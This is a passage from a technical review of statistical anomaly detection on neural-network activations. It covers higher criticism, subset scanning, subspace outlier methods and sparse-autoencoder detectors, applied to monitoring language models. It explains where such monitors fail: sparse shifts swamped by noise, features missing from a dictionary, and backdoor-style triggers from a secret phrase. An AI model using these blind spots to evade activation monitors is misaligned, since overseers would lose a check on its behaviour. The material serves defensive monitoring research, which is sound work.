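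The maximum test in effect always counts at q = 1. Its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range, so it matches the best possible test when β is at least 3/4 but is weaker when β is between 1/2 and 3/4. Donoho and Jin prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits false discoveries among many tests, has the same limitation. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) describes the chi-squared test, which is the sum of squares, as the complement of higher criticism, powerful when β is below 1/2 and, like Fisher's method, weak when β is above 1/2.

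The next table gives the boundaries as shifts for d = 4,096. The last column gives the shift at which the maximum test catches half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR. All shifts are upward, and the test flags only high values.

| Coordinates shifted | β | Boundary, best possible test | Boundary, maximum test | Maximum test catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
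| 8 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Finite width weakens the maximum test much more than the gap between its detection boundary and the best possible one does. The best possible boundary describes the limit as the number of coordinates grows, and 4,096 coordinates are still far from that limit.

#### How large d has to be

Donoho and Jin point out that the sample size needed near the boundary, here the number of coordinates, can be enormous. In one of their calculations, √d coordinates shift with strength r = 0.05, which is above the boundary. The expected surplus at the best cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations for a million coordinates and 2.3 for ten billion. Normal data also reach about 2.5 with ten billion coordinates, because the test takes the largest value over many cut-offs. Detection is therefore guaranteed only for some number of coordinates larger than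 ten billion.

They also simulated a million coordinates, of which 1,000 shifted by 2.04. In normal data, about 23 values exceed 4.07, which is twice the shift. The shifted coordinates add about 21 more, a surplus of 4.3 standard deviations. The same deviation raises the sum of squares by 2.9 standard deviations. The maximum test would catch only about 43% of such cases at a 5% FPR. Higher criticism has an advantage here, but the sum of squares also does reasonably well because β is exactly 1/2.

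The advantage mostly disappears at the width of a language model. Suppose 64 of 4,096 coordinates are each shifted upward by 1.5 standard deviations. The best cut-off is then near 2.3. The number of normal values above it averages about 44, with a standard deviation of 6.6. The shifted coordinates add about 13 to this count, or 2.0 standard deviations, which would be enough to catch more than half of the anomalies if the cut-off were fixed in advance. But higher criticism searches over all cut-offs, and Donoho and Jin's approximation puts the 5% threshold for HC⁺ at about 3.4. The sum of squares catches half of these anomalies without any search.

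#### Coordinates that differ in sensitivity

The theory so far assumes that every shifted coordinate is equally easy to detect. Chan studied data for which this is false, such as two large frequency tables that differ in a few cells. A test can detect smaller differences in cells with larger counts. Plain higher criticism is no longer optimal for such data, because cells where it could never detect a difference still add noise to the test's count.

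Chan's remedy is to compute the statistic only on cells whose total count exceeds a threshold, try several thresholds, and keep the largest result. He proves that this restores optimality and that a threshold also improves the maximum test. An activation detector faces a similar situation if an abnormality adds the same absolute amount to coordinates with different variances, because the shift is then many standard deviations in some coordinates and negligible in others. Chan can identify the sensitive cells from their counts, but variance identifies the sensitive coordinates only if abnormalities actually behave this way.

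### Subset scanning over activations

Subset scanning, the main attempt to apply these ideas to neural networks, looks for the group of nodes (individual neurons or coordinates of a layer) whose activations are jointly most anomalous. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) used it on speech recognisers to find recordings that an attacker had altered to cause wrong transcriptions.

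The method makes no assumption about the shape of the normal distribution. For node j, it compares the test activation $a_j$ with the activations $b_{1j},\dots,b_{Nj}$ of N trusted inputs, and computes an empirical p-value:

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{n: b_{nj}\ge a_j\}}{N+1}$$

It then scores a subset of nodes by how far its p-values depart from what chance would produce. Akinwande and colleagues use the Berk–Jones statistic, which for a subset with K p-values, of which $K_\alpha$ lie below α, is

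$$K\left[\frac{K_\alpha}{K}\log\frac{K_\alpha/K}{\alpha}+\Big(1-\frac{K_\alpha}{K}\Big)\log\frac{1-K_\alpha/K}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

A layer with J nodes has $2^J$ subsets, far too many to check. But for any level α, the best subset always consists of the nodes with the smallest p-values, so only J candidates remain. When the scan covers a single input, all K p-values in a candidate lie at or below its own level. The formula then simplifies, and the anomaly score is

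$$\max_k\; k\,\log\frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

where Akinwande and colleagues consider only p-values below 0.5.

Despite its name, this score tests for small shifts across many nodes rather than sparse deviations. If J = 4,096 and the nodes are independent, $p_{(k)}$ is close to k/J in normal data, and k log(J/k) peaks at k = J/e, or about 1,500 nodes. The score is in effect a count of nodes in the top 37% of their normal range, with a standard deviation of about 31. A single extreme value raises the expected count by 0.6, so about 80 nodes would have to move beyond almost all their trusted values before the scan detected half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR. At the same FPR, it would detect half of the anomalies that raise every node by only 0.03 standard deviations, a shift that neither the maximum nor the sum of squares could detect.

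#### Results on speech and images

On DeepSpeech, one of the two speech recognisers, the scan reached an AUROC of 0.973 on one dataset and 0.982 on another, with 800 trusted recordings. On Lingvo, with 300 trusted recordings and a subtler attack, it reached 0.755. Each figure is for the best of four layers. In another DeepSpeech layer the AUROC was 0.038, so clean recordings almost always scored higher than altered ones. The p-values reflect only unusually high activations, so an attack that lowered activations would have this effect. An operator without labelled attacks would not know which layer to use, or whether to look for unusually high or low activations.

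The altered recordings also provide little evidence about sparse deviations, because both attacks perturb the entire waveform and the results don't show how many nodes the change affected.

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, applied the scan to images from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce realistic images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. They scanned the discriminator's activations, using 5,000 real images as the trusted data in most experiments. Scanning one image at a time gave an AUROC of 0.950 for wholly synthetic faces and 0.999 for real photographs with an edited attribute such as hair colour. A detector based on each layer's average activation had AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.881, respectively. The scan's advantage on partial edits would fit the idea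 that they affect fewer nodes, but the two detectors used activations from different networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selecting nodes.

Cintas and colleagues also replaced Berk–Jones with a higher-criticism score, which favours small subsets with extreme p-values. For single images of synthetic handwritten digits, the AUROC in the discriminator's second convolutional layer fell from 0.956 to 0.661. The higher-criticism score should have done better if only a few nodes had been abnormal, so the result suggests a dense change, as does the calculation above.

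The scan can also search a group of inputs for a subset that shares the same abnormal nodes. It starts with random nodes, finds the most anomalous inputs given those nodes, then the most anomalous nodes given those inputs, and repeats until the score stops rising. For wholly synthetic faces, this raised the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.999, but the higher figure measures a different task: telling groups that contain some synthetic images from groups that contain none. When only 10% of a group was synthetic, the scan found about 90% of the synthetic images in most layers, but more than half of the images it flagged were real. Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning images individually when the proportion is this low.

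#### Results on language models

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied the group scan to language models, including OPT-6.7B, whose layers have 4,096 nodes, the width used in the examples above. The trusted data were true statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya." Each test set had 800 statements, 80 of them false. Because false statements raise the activations of some nodes and lower those of others, one version of the method scans for high and low values separately and combines the results.

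At layer 24, this version found 42% of the false statements, and its precision (the share of flagged statements that are false) averaged 0.69. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other topics found 75%, with a precision of 0.27. The scan wrongly flagged about 4% of the true statements and the classifier about 22%. Because the classifier had both a higher detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate, neither method is clearly better. The scan's precision also varied widely across ten random test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A separate breakdown for the same method, dataset and share of false statements gives a precision of only 0.19 but doesn't name the layer.

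In layer 24, the most anomalous subset contained on average 15% of the nodes for false statements, 42% for stereotypes and 66% for toxic text. Even the smallest of these is about 600 nodes. When half of the statements in the test set were false, which makes the pattern easier to find, the subset shrank to 7%, or about 300 nodes. The subsets were this large even though the scan used a higher-criticism score, which favours small ones. These abnormalities do not look sparse in the model's own coordinates, which is what one would expect if the residual stream has no privileged basis.

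The experiment's design limits what it can show about rare, extreme values. The scan tried only levels α from 0.05 to 0.5, so it treated a value in the top 5% the same as one beyond every trusted value. Donoho and Jin warn that for sparse deviations the useful p-values move closer to zero as d grows, and that tests restricted to a fixed range are "dramatically inefficient". The scan also needs a group of inputs that share an abnormality, which a monitor does not have when the first abnormal input arrives. None of the three studies compares subset scanning with a Mahalanobis or kNN score on the same activations.

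### Correlated coordinates

Neighbouring coordinates in an activation vector are rarely independent, which affects both the false alarms and the sensitivity of these tests. The standard form of higher criticism is more fragile than the maximum test. If coordinates came in groups of 16 identical copies, the count below any p-value level would have four times the standard deviation that the formula assumes, and ordinary inputs would often score above 3.4. The maximum test instead raises fewer false alarms when coordinates are dependent, but it loses sensitivity. If all 4,096 coordinates were copies, the right threshold would be 1.96, and a detector that used 4.37 would raise almost no false alarms but miss most anomalies.

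Correlation can also help, because a value may be unremarkable by itself and still be inconsistent with the other coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and an anomaly shifts only the first, by 2 standard deviations. Given the second coordinate, the first normally varies with a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, so relative to its expected value it has moved by 4.6. For any number of coordinates, the same adjustment comes from multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix and rescaling:

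$$u_i=\frac{\big[\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big]_i}{\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}}$$

Each $u_i$ has a standard deviation of 1 in normal data. If only coordinate i shifts, the square of the shift in $u_i$ equals the deviation's full Mahalanobis size, δ². At d = 4,096, a test on the maximum $|u_i|$ then catches half of such anomalies when δ² is about 18.5, compared with 149 for a test on the sum.

Higher criticism computed after this kind of transformation is called innovated higher criticism. It goes back to Hall and Jin. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) cites their extension of higher criticism to dependent data. The transformation uses the inverse covariance, so it needs as much trusted data as the Mahalanobis distance does. Rescaling along the principal directions would also give independent coordinates, but it would usually spread a single-coordinate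 shift over many of them, where the maximum test can't detect it.

### Heavy tails

A test based on extremes relies on the far tails of the Gaussian distribution, where real activations are least likely to fit it. Suppose each coordinate instead has a double-exponential distribution, whose tails fall off like $e^{-|x|}$, rescaled to standard deviation 1. The Gaussian threshold of 4.37 would then flag nearly every ordinary input. With the correct threshold of 8.0, the maximum test catches only 6% of five-standard-deviation shifts, compared with 75% when the coordinates are Gaussian. The sum of squares catches about 7%. The maximum test does better again for larger shifts. It catches half of them at 7.9 standard deviations, while the sum of squares needs about 15.

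The detection boundary also depends on the noise distribution. Arias-Castro and Wang give it for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the double exponential. With 8 shifted coordinates out of 4,096, the boundary rises from 2.0 standard deviations for Gaussian noise to 2.9 for double-exponential noise. The maximum test matches the best possible test in the Gaussian case, but needs a shift of 4.4 standard deviations when the noise is double-exponential. Heavy tails therefore strengthen the case for counting moderately extreme values, at least in the limit of large d.

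These boundaries assume that the detector knows the normal distribution, but Arias-Castro and Wang show that it sometimes doesn't need to. If normal values are symmetric around zero and every shift is upward, the detector can sort the coordinates by absolute size and look only at their signs. The signs of normal coordinates are like fair coin tosses, so the five largest coordinates are all positive in only one normal input in 32. A refined test adds up the signs from the largest coordinate downwards, divides each partial sum by the square root of the number of signs in it, and takes the maximum. This test reaches the detection boundary for every sparse case in the family, regardless of the shape of the tails. Its assumptions suit clinical trials better than activations, since Rateike and colleagues found that abnormal text moves nodes in both directions.

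### Calibration

Tests usually avoid assumptions about tails by computing p-values from trusted data, as subset scanning does. This requires many trusted inputs when the test relies on single extreme coordinates, because an empirical p-value can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of trusted inputs. The Bonferroni rule keeps the overall FPR at 5% by dividing it among all the tests. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, it requires a p-value of at most 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million, which takes at least 327,679 trusted inputs to reach. With the 5,000 that Cintas and colleagues used, the smallest possible p-value is 66 times too large, so the test can never flag anything.

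Loosening the rule doesn't help. With 10,000 trusted inputs and 16,384 independent features, a new normal input will exceed every trusted value in 1.6 features on average, and about 80% of normal inputs will do so in at least one. The detector can't distinguish an extreme anomaly from these normal inputs, because both get the smallest possible p-value.

Calibrating the maximum itself, by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of M(x) on held-out trusted inputs, requires fewer held-out inputs. Only the distribution of M(x) has to be estimated reliably, so the number of inputs needed no longer depends on the number of features. In principle, 19 held-out inputs are enough for a 5% test. With 1,000, the true FPR will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The threshold accounts for correlation and heavy tails because they affect the maxima of held-out and new inputs in the same way. The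 same procedure works for higher criticism.

The false-positive rate is then correct, but sensitivity may still be poor if a few coordinates have much heavier tails than the rest. Suppose six coordinates each exceed eight standard deviations in 1% of normal inputs, never on the same input. At least one of them then exceeds eight in 6% of inputs, so the calibrated threshold lies above eight, and the test misses a five-standard-deviation shift in any other coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its own 99.9th percentile instead of its standard deviation reduces this problem. Ten thousand trusted inputs are enough to estimate that percentile roughly, since about ten of them lie beyond it.

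## How can a detector find the coordinates that matter?

The maximum test and higher criticism examine every coordinate and base the result on the extreme ones. Subspace outlier detection instead chooses a small set of coordinates first, then measures an ordinary distance within that set. In the running example, the Mahalanobis distance catches 91% of five-standard-deviation shifts among 16 coordinates and 9% among 4,096, so a good choice of coordinates would remove most of the problem. Subspace methods differ mainly in how they choose the set.

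### Coordinates on which the neighbours agree

Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, choose coordinates separately for each point. They first collect a reference set of similar points. Two points count as similar if their lists of nearest neighbours overlap, because irrelevant coordinates blur distances more than they blur these rankings. A coordinate is relevant if the reference set varies little along it, which they define as less than 0.8 times the average variance over all coordinates. If R is the set of relevant coordinates and $\mu_i$ the reference set's mean in coordinate i, the score of a point p is

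$$\mathrm{SOD}(p)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in R}(p_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

They tested the method on 430 points drawn from a Gaussian in three attributes and 20 outliers, then added up to 97 attributes of uniform noise. With all 97 added, the 17 highest-ranked points were still true outliers, while the local outlier factor (LOF) and an angle-based method had become much worse. But the noise attributes had 13 times the variance of the relevant ones, which made them easy to recognise. On 15 career statistics of basketball players, the method had no clear advantage over the angle-based one. Both gave the highest rank to a player who had attempted two three-point shots and made both.

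Rescaling gives every coordinate the same variance, so this method has little basis for choosing among them. If the noise is equal in every coordinate and the reference set has 100 trusted points, about 8% of coordinates, or some 330 out of 4,096, would pass the 0.8 test by chance, and the shifted coordinate would usually not be among them. Without rescaling, the method would favour low-variance coordinates, which would suit the anomalies that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied but not those that Bolluyt and Comaniciu studied.

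### Coordinates that depend on one another

A point can be ordinary in every attribute and still be unusual in combination, like a sensor that reports a common temperature and a common humidity that never occur together. Keller, Müller and Böhm (2012), in *HiCS*, call such a point a non-trivial outlier. Its joint density in a subspace S is far below the product of the densities of its separate attributes:

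$$p_S(x_S)\ll\prod_{i\in S}p_i(x_i)$$

If the attributes in S are independent, the two sides are always equal, so S can't contain a non-trivial outlier and the search can skip it.

Keller and colleagues measure dependence by what they call contrast. They pick one attribute of S at random and a random range for each of the others, then keep the points that fall within all the ranges. They use a standard two-sample test to compare the picked attribute's distribution among these points with its distribution in the full data. If the attributes are independent, the two distributions should match. The contrast is the average difference over many such tests.

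The search starts with all pairs of attributes, keeps those with the highest contrast, merges them into triples, and continues until no candidates remain. It can miss three attributes that are dependent together when every pair of them looks independent. Keller and colleagues give the example of four clusters arranged in a cube, but argue that such cases need a very specific arrangement.

The final score is the average LOF over the best subspaces. On synthetic data with 10 to 100 attributes and outliers hidden in two to five of them, the method ranked outliers better than LOF on all attributes, LOF on random subspaces, or two earlier search methods. Reducing the data with principal components before applying LOF gave AUROCs close to 0.5, because the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones in which outliers deviate.

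Keller and colleagues call a single large shift a "trivial" outlier and leave it to tests on single attributes. Their method is meant for deviations that break a relation between coordinates. When the relation is linear, the inverse-covariance adjustment described with the maximum test reveals the break without a search, so contrast would help most where activations depend on one another nonlinearly.

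### Random subsets

Feature bagging avoids the search by drawing subsets of coordinates at random, scoring the input in each and combining the scores. If the score is a squared distance and each subset contains a share f of the coordinates, the average over many subsets approaches

$$f\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2$$

The averaged score is the global score times a constant, so averaging brings back the swamping that the subsets were supposed to avoid. This result is only approximate for LOF, which is not a simple sum, but most subsets still miss the shifted coordinate. With ten coordinates per subset at d = 4,096, only about one subset in 410 includes it.

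A detector could take the highest score instead. With 1,000 random subsets of ten coordinates, it would catch just under half of the five-standard-deviation shifts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 9% for the global score and 75% for the maximum test on single coordinates. It does worse than the single-coordinate test because each subset containing the shifted coordinate also includes noise from nine others, and about 9% of the time no subset contains the shifted coordinate. Keller and colleagues preferred the average because they found the maximum too sensitive to chance fluctuations, especially with many subspaces.

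*Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (Liu and Fokoué, 2015) uses random draws to select coordinates rather than to average scores. Each draw consists of a random resample of the data and up to √d coordinates (64 at d = 4,096). The method computes the determinant of each draw's covariance matrix, which is small if the points lie close together or the coordinates are strongly correlated. It keeps the draws with the smallest determinants, selects the coordinates that appear in them most often, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on those. This helps when there are too few data points to invert the full covariance matrix. But it chooses the coordinates in which the bulk of the data is tightest, and these may not be the ones an anomaly changes.

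The isolation forest described earlier also picks a random coordinate at each split, and it usually doesn't test the one that has shifted. Adding trees would hardly help. At d = 4,096, an input must pass through 512 trees before we would expect one split to use the shifted coordinate. Even if that split isolated the anomaly four splits sooner, the average number of splits per tree, which determines the score, would fall by less than 0.01.

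### The size of the search and the bias it creates

A space with 4,096 coordinates has $2^{4096}$ subsets, or about $10^{1233}$. These include 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and nearly 10 quadrillion sets of five. The largest synthetic dataset that Keller and colleagues used had 4,950 pairs.

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, criticise the usual searches for relying on heuristic measures of quality. In their example, some points lie on a plane and the rest on a line perpendicular to it, and a leading search method gave nearly all its weight to one of the two.

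They train a generative network, V-GAN, to produce random projections U that leave the distribution of the data unchanged:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}=\mathbb{P}_{Ux}$$

In the example, a suitable U projects onto the plane or the line with the right probabilities. The network generates subspaces, so it doesn't have to search through all subsets. On 42 real datasets in the one-class setting, combining detectors across these subspaces worked significantly better than competing methods for selecting subspaces or features. The condition suits data that fall into several lower-dimensional groups. If the data are noise spread evenly across the coordinates, no such projection exists, because setting any coordinate to zero changes the distribution.

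All of these methods choose coordinates from the bulk of the data. A detector could instead choose them from the test input, by taking the subset in which it looks most abnormal, but its threshold would have to account for the fact that every input looks abnormal in some subset. At d = 4,096 in even noise, the squared offsets of a normal input's five most extreme coordinates add up to about 61. For five coordinates chosen in advance, the sum would average 5 and exceed 61 only about once in 100 billion inputs. An operator who set the threshold as if the coordinates had been chosen in advance would therefore flag almost every input. This error is called data-snooping bias, and it comes from using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

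Running the same search on held-out trusted inputs corrects the false-positive rate, but the search still reduces sensitivity. If five coordinates are chosen in advance, including the shifted one, an anomaly's score averages 30, compared with 5 for normal inputs. If the detector instead picks the five most extreme coordinates after seeing each input, the averages are 76 and 61.

Choosing coordinates for each input is easier to defend as a way to explain a flag. Dang, Assent and colleagues find subspaces that separate an outlier well from regular points while preserving the data's local structure, so the subspaces also show why the point is unusual.

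### Subspace Nearest Neighbor

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) applies a subspace method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, to neural network features. It uses image classifiers, so the relevant coordinates can be defined as those the classifier needs to recognise each class.

Let h(x) be the m features in the classifier's last hidden layer and $w_c$ the weights for class c. An ordinary classifier scores the class by adding up all m products of weight and feature. Ghosal and colleagues apply a mask R that keeps only s of the features, chosen separately for each class and input to make the score as high as possible:

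$$f_c(x)=\max_{R\in\{0,1\}^m,\ \lVert R\rVert_1=s}\ \langle w_c,\;h(x)\odot R\rangle$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The best mask keeps the s largest products, so finding it requires no search. If the products are 2.0, 1.5, 0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.8, an ordinary classifier gives the class a score of 2.5, but with s = 2 the score is 3.5. Training uses these masked scores in the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. The network therefore learns to recognise each class from a few strong features. In most experiments s is a quarter of m, or about 85 of 342 features.

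At test time, the method rescales the full vector h(x) to length 1 and computes an ordinary kNN score on all m features, without using the mask. It is therefore still a global detector, applied to a network whose training has changed the features.

#### What the theorem proves

The theoretical argument treats the kNN distance as an estimate of density. Let Δ(m) be the true difference in average density between normal and anomalous regions, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ the difference as estimated from kNN distances with N training points. Ghosal and colleagues show that

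$$\hat\Delta(m)\ \ge\ \Delta(m)-O\!\left(\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{1/m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

The error term grows with the dimension m. With k = 20 and N = 50,000, $(k/N)^{1/m}$ is 0.02 in two dimensions, 0.46 in ten, 0.91 in 85 and 0.98 in 342. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the estimated difference is likely to vanish in high dimensions, which would make normal and anomalous inputs indistinguishable.

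A lower bound can't establish this, because the estimated difference may be large even when the error term is large and the bound guarantees very little. An inaccurate density estimate can still rank inputs correctly, and plain kNN on the unmodified network detected more than half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR. The formula also gives little reason to expect much from a subspace of 85 features, since the error term is almost as large there as with all 342.

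#### Results on images

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with images from six other datasets as anomalies. Subspace Nearest Neighbor reduced the average FPR95 (the share of anomalies missed) from 47.21% to 31.25%. AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.908, and classification accuracy did not fall.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, kNN score | 47.21% | 0.853 |
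| Random masks | 42.21% | 0.850 |
| Masks that keep the least relevant features | 63.96% | 0.808 |
| Subspace Nearest Neighbor | 31.25% | 0.908 |

Random masks gave less than a third of the FPR95 improvement that selected masks of the same size gave, and they did not improve AUROC. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from what the network learns when it has to rely on relevant features, not just from the number of features. The benefit also depends on the score. With the Mahalanobis distance instead of kNN, the same training reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 56.93% to 55.05%.

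The method has two practical drawbacks for a language model. It requires retraining the network, so the operator would have to monitor a changed model. It also defines relevance by labelled classes, and an abnormality might affect only features that aren't needed to identify any class. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results on image classifiers support this possibility.

### Superposition and the choice of basis

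Subspace methods assume that the anomaly is sparse in the coordinates they search. In its introduction to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) explains that individual neurons in a language model tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each encodes many concepts at once. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

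In a simple model of superposition, 16,384 features have random directions of length 1 in a 4,096-dimensional space, and each input activates about 100 of them at strength 1. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size. If we measure an inactive feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, the 100 active features add noise with a standard deviation of only √100/64, or about 0.16.

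Suppose an abnormality activates one additional feature. The projection onto that feature's direction rises by 1, or 6.4 standard deviations of the noise. But each neuron coordinate changes by only about a tenth of its standard deviation, so a maximum test on neurons would miss the abnormality. The squared length of the vector rises from about 100 to 101. If the number of active features varies by ten between normal inputs, the squared length also varies by about ten, so a global detector would catch only about 6% of these anomalies at a 5% false positive rate.

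Besides the feature directions, a detector needs to know which features are active on an input and how often each is active on trusted data. The largest projection doesn't set an anomaly apart, because every normal input also has about 100 features with equally large projections. An active feature can be strong evidence of an anomaly only if it is rarely active on trusted data.

An SAE attempts to recover these directions from activations alone. Early SAEs on a small language model found features with descriptions as specific as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". If an abnormality corresponds to a feature like these, it is sparse in the SAE's dictionary.

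### When the dictionary lacks the feature

The main objection to using SAEs as anomaly detectors is that their dictionary is learned from data. If that data is all normal, the dictionary may have no feature for the anomaly. The features that are rarest in trusted data are the most informative for detection, but learning them reduces the SAE's training loss the least.

The training objective favors common features over rare ones in a dictionary of limited size, because common features can reduce the average reconstruction error more. A feature that is active at strength a on a share p of inputs can reduce this error by at most about pa². In the model above, a typical feature is active on 0.6% of inputs. For a feature of the same strength that is active on one input in a million, the maximum reduction is about 6,000 times smaller, and for one that never occurs in the training data, it is zero.

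If the SAE has no feature for the anomaly, its activations may hardly change. With random directions, the closest of its 16,384 features has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the missing one. Activating the missing feature at strength 1 would therefore change the closest feature by about 0.06, well within the noise. In a real dictionary, a related feature may respond more strongly, but that feature could also be common in normal inputs.

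#### Training on untrusted data as well

A developer can train the SAE on trusted and untrusted data together, without labels, and then use only the trusted data to learn what normal feature values look like. If the untrusted data already contains the anomalies, the SAE may learn their features, and a feature that is active only on untrusted inputs would stand out. This setup resembles the "offline" setting of Johnston and colleagues.

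This doesn't help with an abnormality that first appears after training, and it helps only to a limited extent with rare ones. If one untrusted input in 10,000 activates the feature, it still has only about 1/60 as much influence on training as a typical feature. An SAE trained on a broad range of public text has a similar advantage over one trained on a narrow trusted set, because its training data covers more topics. But if only a secret phrase triggers a behaviour, that text may not include any examples of it.

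#### Scoring the reconstruction error

If the dictionary can't represent the anomaly, the SAE should reconstruct its activation vector badly, so the detector can use the reconstruction error as its score. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo did this for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), using principal components instead of an SAE. They pointed out that an anomaly can look normal after projection onto the leading components, so a density model within that subspace misses it. The reconstruction error may still reveal the anomaly because it measures the part that the projection discards.

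Ndiour and colleagues' results varied widely between layers. For a classifier trained on small photographs, with house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC of the reconstruction error was 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, but 0.485 and 0.772 at two layers farther back. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.952, 0.864 and 0.946 at the same three layers. They also used a separate set of anomalous images to choose how many components to keep, which a strictly one-class detector would not have.

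The reconstruction error is a sum over all d coordinates, so noise can swamp a sparse deviation here too, although the SAE removes much of the noise. Suppose the SAE explains 90% of the variance in every coordinate and leaves independent Gaussian errors. The standard deviation of the errors is then 0.32 times that of the original activations. At d = 4,096, catching half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR requires a shift of 3.9 original standard deviations, compared with 12.2 for the squared Mahalanobis distance. If existing features can reconstruct half of the shift, the required shift doubles to 7.7.

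These gains don't depend on sparsity. A dense autoencoder with the same accuracy on normal inputs would reduce the noise just as much, and it is hard to predict which of the two would reconstruct less of the anomaly. Unfamiliar but harmless text may also have a high reconstruction error, and massive activations can dominate the error unless the detector handles them separately. Above all, the score misses any abnormality made up of features in the dictionary, because the SAE reconstructs those well.

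#### Looking for unusual combinations

Such an abnormality may still combine known features that are each common in trusted data but rarely occur together there. Keller and colleagues call this kind of input a non-trivial outlier. A detector could also look for unusual connections in how features influence one another from layer to layer.

Checking pairs of features brings back the search problem. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and an input with 100 active features activates 4,950 of them. If features were independent and equally common, a given pair would occur together in about one input in 27,000. In 10,000 trusted inputs, 69% of pairs would never occur, so a new normal input would contain about 3,400 pairs absent from the trusted data. A million trusted inputs would cover nearly all pairs under these assumptions, but real features differ widely in frequency, and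 pairs of rare features would still be missing.

The detector therefore has to limit the pairs it considers, for example to pairs of common features that almost never occur together. It would then miss combinations of rarer features, and it would also miss anything that depends on a feature the dictionary lacks.

### Are SAE features useful and stable enough?

Most of the evidence on whether SAE features are useful comes from tasks other than anomaly detection, and much of it is unfavourable. Peng, Movva and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the original activations. In the second, Wu and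 colleagues tested 500 concepts on a smaller model from the same family, and four simple baselines detected them better than the SAE did. After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research.

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the result partly by the loss of information, since a reconstruction contains less than the original activation. This loss matters for a classifier with labels, which can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, but it matters less in a comparison with a global anomaly detector, which has all the information but can't separate it from the noise. The evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues is still discouraging because it included cases with few labelled examples. If SAE features matched the concepts closely, a classifier should have benefited most in those cases, since it would have needed to find only one or two relevant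 features.

The paper argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. It cites work that used SAE features to find which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement, and work that traced which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem. This argument supports using SAEs for anomaly detection, which also concerns concepts that nobody can name in advance. But in the headline study, the researchers could measure engagement and select the features that predicted it. A one-class detector has no such outcome to use, so it must rely on trusted data alone to determine which unusual features to flag.

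SAE features also have to behave consistently. Some features in a dictionary are dead, meaning they are never active. In feature absorption, a more specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. A feature for a broad topic may then stay inactive on some inputs about that topic, so its absence or rarity is a less reliable sign of anything unusual. Peng, Movva and colleagues mention variants of the SAE design that reduce both problems, and they expect the best design to keep changing.

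The dictionary can also depend on the random starting point of training, because many dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. An anomaly that is sparse in one dictionary might be spread over several features in another, or might not be captured by its features at all. It is therefore hard to generalise from a detection result based on a single SAE, so an evaluation should repeat the test with several SAEs trained on the same data.

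## Do feature-selective detectors beat global ones on transformer activations?

Feature-selective detectors have a small measured advantage on language models. Chen and colleagues compared two detectors built on SAE features with several global detectors on activations from six models. Their best feature-selective detector averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over the five larger models, compared with 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the raw activations.

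### The premise and the data

Chen and colleagues start from a property they call local sparsity. Each input activates only a small fraction of the dictionary's 16,384 features, and similar inputs should activate mostly the same ones. If so, a detector could work in a much smaller space by comparing each input only with similar safe inputs, on the few features that matter for that group.

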